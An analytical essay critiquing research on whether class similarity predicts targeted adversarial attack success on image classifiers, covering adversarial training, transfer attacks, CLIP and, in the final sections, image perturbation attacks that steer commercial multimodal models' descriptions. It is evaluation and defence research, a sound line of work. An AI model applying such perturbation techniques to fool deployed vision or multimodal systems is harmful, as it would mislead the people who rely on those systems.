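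Filus and Cruz-Duarte plot the static scores without listing them, but the dynamic scores give a rough upper limit. In the PGD runs, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded, so the dynamic score is nearly equal to the static score for that victim and those images. A source's highest dynamic score is at least as high as its PGD scores, so the static score for the same images can't exceed it by more than about 0.01.

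| Similarity source | Highest dynamic score, most similar | Highest dynamic score, least similar |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| WordNet | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| BERT | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| TinyLLAMA | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Random targets would average about 0.50. By this measure, WordNet's least similar classes are no farther away in the victims' own ordering than randomly chosen classes. The least similar classes chosen by BERT and TinyLLAMA score slightly above the random level, and those chosen by CLIP exceed it by at most about 0.07. The most similar targets score 0.16 to 0.27 below the random level. Nearly all the information that class names give about the victims' ordering therefore concerns which classes are close to the true class. This fits the geometry of classifier weights, in which most of the distant classes have about the same cosine with the true class, so their order means little.

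(The images don't cover all the classes, so the static scores over all of ImageNet could differ a little from these ceilings. The highest and lowest success rates in the paper are all whole numbers of images out of 884, which suggests that each run used 884 images.)

A class halfway down the victim's ordering could still be harder to reach than a random one, because the weights don't capture everything that makes a target hard. Only attacks on random targets could show this. The nearest thing to a baseline is the old FGSM result on Inception v3, where the attack hit a random target on 2 percent of images. FGSM's success rate of 0 to 1 percent on CLIP's least similar targets doesn't look much lower. Rates this low can't separate hard targets from very hard ones, and PGD's rates don't separate easy targets from hard ones either.

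It would also help to know how many different targets each table contains. If the sorting algorithm always breaks WordNet's ties the same way, it could pick the same few classes as the least similar target for hundreds of true classes. The same could happen with a language model if a class with an odd name is far from all the others. The averages would then depend heavily on how easy those few targets are to reach. This might explain why, on MobileNetV2, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached WordNet's least similar targets for 24 percent of images but CLIP's for only 9 percent. This is a guess, because Filus and Cruz-Duarte don't report the number of distinct targets.

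The paper doesn't report a correlation between static scores and attack success either. Four sources are too few for a useful correlation, but the experiment includes thousands of image-target pairs, and a correlation over those would have been informative.

### What Filus and Cruz-Duarte could reply

The best reply is that much of this criticism is aimed at a claim Filus and Cruz-Duarte make only in passing. They mostly describe the static score as a measure of compatibility between a similarity source and a vision model, and that use doesn't require evidence from attacks. If CLIP's nearest classes are also near in ResNet50V2's weights, the two are compatible in that respect, and the static score measures this directly.

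This is a fair defence of the static score as a tool for choosing a source. It doesn't cover their broader claim that static similarities "anticipate the behavior of models under attack". That behaviour includes whether the attack succeeds, and comparing the static score with another score that contains it cannot test whether it predicts success.

They could also reply that weak attacks matter. Real attackers often have few queries, little time or no access to the weights, and the choice of target made a big difference against such attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) supports the general point that an evaluation should fit its purpose. It says that defending a spam detector against a real adversary who can't directly access it calls for a very different evaluation from studying the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system.

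SPSA is the best example for this reply because it requires only the model's scores. Its success rate on MobileNetV2 fell from 0.36 with the target classes CLIP rated most similar to 0.01 with those it rated least similar. FGSM and a shortened Carlini-Wagner attack are weaker examples because anyone who can compute the gradients they require can also run PGD.

The reply fails for worst-case safety. PGD reached the same least similar targets, on the same three networks, at least 99 percent of the time. A defender who had ruled out those targets because of the SPSA results would have been wrong about nearly every image once an attacker had the weights. In these results, similarity predicts how well a weak attack will work, which is useful to know but is not the same as the model's vulnerability.

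### A test that could fail

A better test would start from pairs of classes instead of sources. It could use 100 true classes and, for each, ten targets spread across the victim's ordering from the nearest class to the farthest, plus five drawn at random. With twenty images per true class, this would take 30,000 attacks at each strength, or 90,000 on one victim at three strengths. That is slightly fewer than the roughly 106,000 attacks Filus and Cruz-Duarte seem to have run.

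The strength of the attacks matters more than the number of different attacks. PGD with three values of ε, chosen to give typical success rates of around 20, 50 and 80 percent, would avoid both saturation and near-total failure. The tester would also run a strong attack to the end on every image and record the smallest change that reached the target. If success rate and smallest change rank the class pairs in the same order, the result doesn't depend on one choice of attack. A different order would show that which targets are hard depends on the attacker.

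*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) shows the kind of grid this would produce, though for radio signals. It attacked a classifier with 24 types of signal and recorded, for each true class s and target t,

A(s, t) = (number of examples of s that receive label t) / (number of examples of s)

Even with PGD, the most successful of its attacks, some true classes and some targets were much more amenable to targeted attacks than others. A grid like that needs careful reading. If a target is easy from everywhere, it will be easy from similar classes too, and similarity may get credit for a property of the target alone. So the test needs a second baseline besides random targets, which is each target's average difficulty when the attacks start from other true classes. Similarity has to improve on that average to count as a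 predictor. (The baseline itself takes attacks to compute, so it is only a check on the advance estimate and can't replace it.)

The main result should be the rank correlation between the estimate and the required change, computed within each true class and averaged over the hundred classes. Using the same twenty images for all fifteen targets removes most of the effect of differences between images, because an image that is generally hard to attack requires a larger change for every target. Jere and colleagues found that deer were easier to attack than trucks, and pooling all the pairs would mix such differences between true classes with the differences between targets for a single class.

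No estimate could reach a correlation of 1 in such a test, because the measurements are noisy. With twenty images and a true success rate of 30 percent, chance moves the measured rate by about 10 points either way. The tester can find the practical limit by splitting the images in half and checking how well the results from one half predict those from the other.

Repeating the calculation without the fifty classes nearest to each true class would be a useful test. Given the geometry, the correlation will probably mostly disappear. A static score that still correlated with the dynamic one would be far more useful than the present evidence leads us to expect, though even one that didn't could be a good way to find the few easiest targets. In either case, the tester should choose the similarity source and any cut-offs using one set of victim models, then try them unchanged on other models.

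A smaller check is possible without running new attacks. MIM on ResNet50V2, aimed at CLIP's least similar targets, succeeded on about 707 images and failed on about 177, assuming each run used 884. Those targets are probably scattered widely over the victim's ordering, since they average no more than about 0.57. If the targets the attack missed rank clearly higher than the ones it hit, closeness in the weights predicted success on individual images, within a single source and a single attack. Filus and Cruz-Duarte say their repository holds all the study's results, so the check would probably take an afternoon.

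## Whether the estimate carries over to other models and to hidden weights

Filus and Cruz-Duarte's PGD attacks reached nearly every target because the networks had no defences and the attacks could use their weights. Attacks are harder when a model has been trained to resist them or its weights are secret. Strong attacks then fail often enough that class similarity could help predict which ones succeed. However, most of the evidence from these settings is about related subjects, such as mistakes of any kind, a model's ranking of labels for one image, or how alike two images are.

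### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training attacks the training images and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. It leaves some classes much more vulnerable than others, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that the vulnerable classes are those that closely resemble other classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a method that rewards correct labels on ordinary images and penalises changes in the output under attack. They then measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly when an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. It averaged 49.8 percent but was only 21.3 percent for cats, the worst class. The network was much more likely to mislabel attacked cats as dogs or other similar animals than as vehicles.

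In their most telling experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two networks on cats and four other classes. The other classes were horses, deer, dogs and birds in the first network, and planes, ships, trucks and cars in the second. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy in the first network and the highest in the second. The cat images were the same both times, so the cats alone can't explain the difficulty. This suggests that an attack's difficulty depends partly on which other classes the network has to tell apart, whereas Jere and colleagues' grid had suggested that much of it belongs to single classes.

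Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only two classes, pairing birds with deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. The farther the other class was from birds, the more bird images were still classified correctly after the attack. With two classes there is only one possible wrong label, so these untargeted attacks were in effect targeted. But because each pair had its own network, the experiment shows how well a network can learn to separate two classes, which is not quite the same as how easily an attack can push bird images into each of three other classes within a single network.

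They support this with a proof for a simple classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. Their harder class is more spread out than the other, but the effect is easier to see if both have a spread of 1 in each of n dimensions. If the centres are 2m apart in every dimension and the attacker can move each coordinate by ε, with ε smaller than m, the error is

error = Φ(−√n · (m − ε))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below z. Take n = 100 and ε = 0.1. When m shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the error without an attack rises from 0.1 to 2.3 percent, but the error under attack rises from 2.3 to 15.9 percent. So moving two classes closer together does much more harm when there is an attacker.

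Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Lee and colleagues found that a class's robust accuracy correlated significantly with its average distance from the other nine, but not with how much its own images varied. They measured distance between the classes' average feature vectors. Computing these vectors requires labelled images, so class names or classifier weights alone are not enough. The distance also ranks true classes by how exposed they are to attack and doesn't show which targets are easiest to reach.

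If neighbours cause the weakness, training that takes them into account should help. *DAFA* proposes a method of the same name that shifts training effort to a hard class, mainly from the easier classes that resemble it. Here is how it compares, under the same settings, with plain TRADES and the rival method that best protects the worst class.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
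|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| TRADES with WAT | 47.0% | 28.8% |
| TRADES with DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% |

WAT, which concentrates on the worst classes, achieves most of the same gain for the worst class. DAFA leads it by 1.7 points, which is not much larger than the spread between training runs, over a point for each method. DAFA's clearer advantage is that it hardly lowers the average. On CIFAR-100 the worst class improved only from 1.3 to 2.3 percent, so attacks still succeeded on nearly all of its images.

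The choice of similarity measure mattered little for DAFA. It normally uses the probability that the network assigns to one class for images of another, which can differ between the two directions. When Lee and colleagues swapped the direction, the worst class scored 30.2 percent. When they used cosines between average feature vectors, which are symmetric, it scored 29.6 percent. A symmetric measure may be good enough for deciding how to train, even though it misses large differences between directions that matter for predicting single attacks.

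### Transfer attacks and the rank of the target

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, provide the best evidence on how the target affects transfer attacks, which the attacker computes on another network. They used 1,000 images from the same NIPS competition as Filus and Cruz-Duarte and limited pixel changes to 16 out of 255. For each unaltered image, they ranked the classes from most to least probable and chose targets at various ranks.

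| Place of the target in the list | Cross-entropy attack | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 65.1% |
| 1000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

The two attacks differ only in their objective. The cross-entropy attack uses the ordinary training loss, whose gradient with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability that the known network assigns to the target. Once p reaches 0.99, this gradient is only a hundredth of its original size. The logit attack raises the target's logit directly, so its gradient with respect to that logit stays constant and the attack keeps improving with more steps.

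Cross-entropy outperforms the logit attack on second-ranked targets, but it succeeds less than half as often on the lowest-ranked ones. A tester who used only second-ranked targets would therefore conclude that cross-entropy is the stronger attack overall. A table of most similar targets could mislead a tester in the same way, because those targets will often rank near the top.

In the lower half of the table, success under the logit attack falls 12 points over the last 200 places, more than the 9 points between 2nd and 200th place. This is surprising because the geometry of classifier weights suggests that distant targets should be about equally hard. One possible explanation is that an image's scores bunch together in the middle of the list and spread out at both ends, so the last 200 places cover a large drop in score. The ranking also depends on the particular image, so a table of label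 names can't reproduce it. Such a table would probably also fail to identify the targets at the bottom of the list, since even CLIP's least similar targets were at most slightly farther down the victim models' own rankings than random ones.

### Which network the attack comes from

The choice of networks can matter more than the choice of target. When Zhao and colleagues computed logit attacks on a ResNet-50, 72.5 percent reached their targets on DenseNet-121, 62.7 percent on VGG-16 and 9.4 percent on Inception v3, with the same images and targets for all three victims. When they computed the attacks on Inception v3 instead, only 5.3 percent succeeded against DenseNet-121. A score for the true class and the target class can't explain the difference between 72.5 and 5.3 percent for the same victim.

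*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) found a similar spread with random targets. Cross-entropy attacks made on a ResNet-50 succeeded on 44.9 percent of images against DenseNet-121, 30.5 percent against VGG-16 and 3.9 percent against Inception v3. Fine-tuning the attacked images raised these rates to 66.3, 60.2 and 13.6 percent. The models stayed in the same order, but the ratio between the highest and lowest rates fell from more than eleven to about five, so how vulnerable one model is relative to another depends on how good the attack is.

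Inferring targeted vulnerability from untargeted results is also risky. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.39 between the success rates of targeted and untargeted transfer attacks. A network that resists transferred attacks can also be a good source of them. In the same paper, AlexNet, an old and simple network, was the hardest to attack by transfer for 8 of 14 attacks, and attacks computed on it transferred best, also for 8 of 14.

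A transfer attack works only if the change that moves an image towards the target class in the attacker's network also does so in the victim's. Two classes that are close in the victim's weights may be far apart in the attacker's, which would make an estimate from the victim's weights less reliable. An estimate from label names might have an advantage here because it doesn't depend on either network's weights. Nobody in this literature seems to have compared the two estimates on transfer attacks.

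Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, used the similarity of two networks, instead of two classes, to try to predict attack transfer. They recorded both networks' feature vectors for the same images. They then built a low-dimensional map from one network's vectors, placed the other's on it, and measured the distance between the two sets of points. The distance is 0 if the sets coincide and approaches 1 if they barely overlap. Between a ResNet and a MobileNet, it was 0.09 on synthetic pictures of ImageNet objects, 0.12 on pictures of clothing and 0.22 on satellite images.

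Over five networks and three datasets, similarity had a correlation of 0.56 with the success of transferred FGSM attacks, so it accounts for about a third of the variance. That is useful for a measure that uses no information about the attack. However, it needs images and the victim's feature vectors, and a commercial service that returns only labels won't supply those vectors. The distance also depends on the point that lies farthest from the other set, so one odd image can change it a lot. And because it gives one number for a pair of networks and a dataset, it can't show which target is easiest.

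Predicting whether an individual attack will transfer looks even harder. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated the probability that attacks starting from each image would transfer. For targeted attacks, the average probability was 0.02, and no image exceeded 0.6. The paper concludes that the transfer of an individual example is difficult to predict.

Real services add a further problem, because their labels may differ from the attacker's. Zhao and colleagues sent 100 attacked images to Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels with a confidence of at least 50 percent. The logit attack got the target onto the list for 18 images and removed the correct label for 51. Since Google's labels don't match ImageNet's, Zhao and colleagues counted classes with similar meanings as the same class. This is reasonable, but it favours similar pairs, because a photograph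 of a sled dog, for example, may get the label "husky" without any attack.

### When label names are the weights

When CLIP classifies images, the embeddings of the label names serve as the classifier weights. CLIP can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user types in the label names, CLIP turns each into an embedding, and it predicts the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding.

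If a tester also uses this CLIP model as the similarity source, the static score is perfect by construction, whether or not similarity is related to vulnerability. The static score could still be meaningful with another source, such as WordNet.

Zero-shot CLIP also satisfies two of the simplifications behind the boundary distance, since every label vector has length 1 and there are no added constants. The remaining simplification, that the image is a perfect example of its class, fits less well. Suppose the embedding of a husky photograph has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the label "husky". Then its component along the label vector has length 0.3, and its component perpendicular to that vector has length √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95.

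If two targets have labels with cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 with "husky", the formula for a perfect example gives boundary distances of 0.3 × 0.32 ≈ 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the more similar target is closer by about 0.06. The rest of the photograph's embedding can in principle change either distance by more than 0.8, and a net change of 0.06 is enough to reverse the order. Which target is easier may therefore depend on the photograph, even when names and weights agree completely.

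(Part of that remainder may be common to all photographs, because CLIP embeds pictures and text in somewhat different ways. If so, a tester could estimate it from a few sample images and correct for it.)

Zero-shot classification would also allow a better-controlled version of the cat experiment. Lee and colleagues had to train a new network for each set of classes, which changed the features as well as the labels. With CLIP, a tester could keep the network and the photographs fixed and change only the list of class names. If attacks from "husky" to "dogsled" often end at "malamute", removing "malamute" from the list should raise the targeted success rate. The tester could also reword a label. Changing "crane" to "construction crane" moves that class's vector, which could make the class easier or harder to target.

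### Models that describe pictures

A multimodal language model takes in images and text and answers in text. It has no fixed list of classes with a weight vector for each, so the static score isn't defined for it. Researchers can instead compare the image under attack (the source) with a second image whose content the attacker wants the model to report (the target).

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked six open and six commercial models this way, using the same 1,000 pairs of images for each. On all 12 models, the average CLIP similarity between the two images was higher for successful attacks than for failed ones. The averages were 0.474 for successes and 0.466 for failures on the open models, and 0.475 and 0.466 on the commercial ones.

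These differences are very small. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1, a randomly chosen successful attack would involve a more similar pair of classes than a randomly chosen failed one only about 52 or 53 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figure would be about 55 percent. In either case, knowing a pair's similarity would barely help a tester predict whether an attack on it would succeed.

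Agreement across all 12 models is weaker evidence than it would be from independent models, because these were tested on the same pairs and, since these are transfer attacks, probably on the same altered images. If the models were independent and similarity had no effect, the chance of all 12 differences favouring the successes would be 1 in 4,096. With shared pairs, a few dozen that happen to be both similar and easy to attack could raise the average similarity of the successes on every model.

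The comparison also uses images rather than labels. Two photographs of dogs can look very different, while photographs of a bus and a fire engine can both show a large red vehicle on a street. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a table of class names would work on these models. Image similarity does badly here, even though one might expect it to do better than name similarity because images include details that names leave out.

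Pair similarity also cannot rank the models by vulnerability, because it is the same for every victim model. The attack M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 38 percent of the pairs against GPT-5.4 and 72 percent against Claude Opus 4.8. The ranking can also change with the attack. M-Attack-v2 succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63 percent) than against Gemini 3.5 Flash (53 percent), but another attack, MPCAttack, succeeded less often against Sonnet (62 percent) than against Gemini (67 percent).

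### Judging success by similarity

Because there were no labels to compare, Jia and colleagues judged an attack's success by asking each model to describe the altered image and the target image, then having GPT-4o rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted a rating of 0.5 or more as success. This scoring method could by itself produce the association with source-target similarity. If the source shows a dog on a beach and the target a dog in a park, the two descriptions overlap even without an attack.

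Their own results suggest that this rarely happens outright. One of the attacks they tested, COA, hardly worked at all, so its ratings are roughly what an attack with no effect would get. The average rating was 0.018 on the open models and 0.015 on the commercial ones, and only one or two pairs in a thousand passed. Similar pairs could still get higher ratings when an attack partly works. If a weak attack raises an unrelated pair's rating to 0.4, it may raise a related pair's to 0.5, and it wouldn't take many such cases to produce a difference in averages as small as 0.008.

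*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same test as Jia and colleagues but required a rating above 0.5, whereas Jia and colleagues also counted a rating of exactly 0.5 as a success. Many pairs may get exactly 0.5 if the judging model tends to give round numbers. Both groups tested four of the same attacks on GPT-5.4, each with 1,000 pairs and the same limit on pixel changes.

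| Attack on GPT-5.4 | Success in Jia and colleagues | Success in Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 21.9% | 29.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 38.3% | 46.5% |
| MPCAttack | 39.0% | 43.5% |

The study with the stricter rule reported the higher success rates, so other differences between the studies must have mattered more. For example, Jia and colleagues ran these attacks with the same surrogate models they used for their own attack, while Nie and colleagues used the original implementations. Anyone predicting a success rate for GPT-5.4 would first have to choose which study's procedure the prediction assumes.

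A fixed cut-off can also change which attack looks stronger. When Nie and colleagues limited pixel changes to 12 out of 255 and tested against Qwen 3.5, MPCAttack passed the 0.5 cut-off on 75 percent of images and their own attack on 71 percent, but their own attack had the higher average rating, 0.636 against 0.619. Raising the cut-off favors an attack that copies the target closely on fewer images over one that moves many images part of the way. For the same reason, the choice of cut-off could change how large the effect of source-target similarity appears.

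A fairer test of similarity would score how closely the description of the unaltered source matches that of the target, then count only the increase after the attack, so that close pairs wouldn't score higher for what they already had in common.
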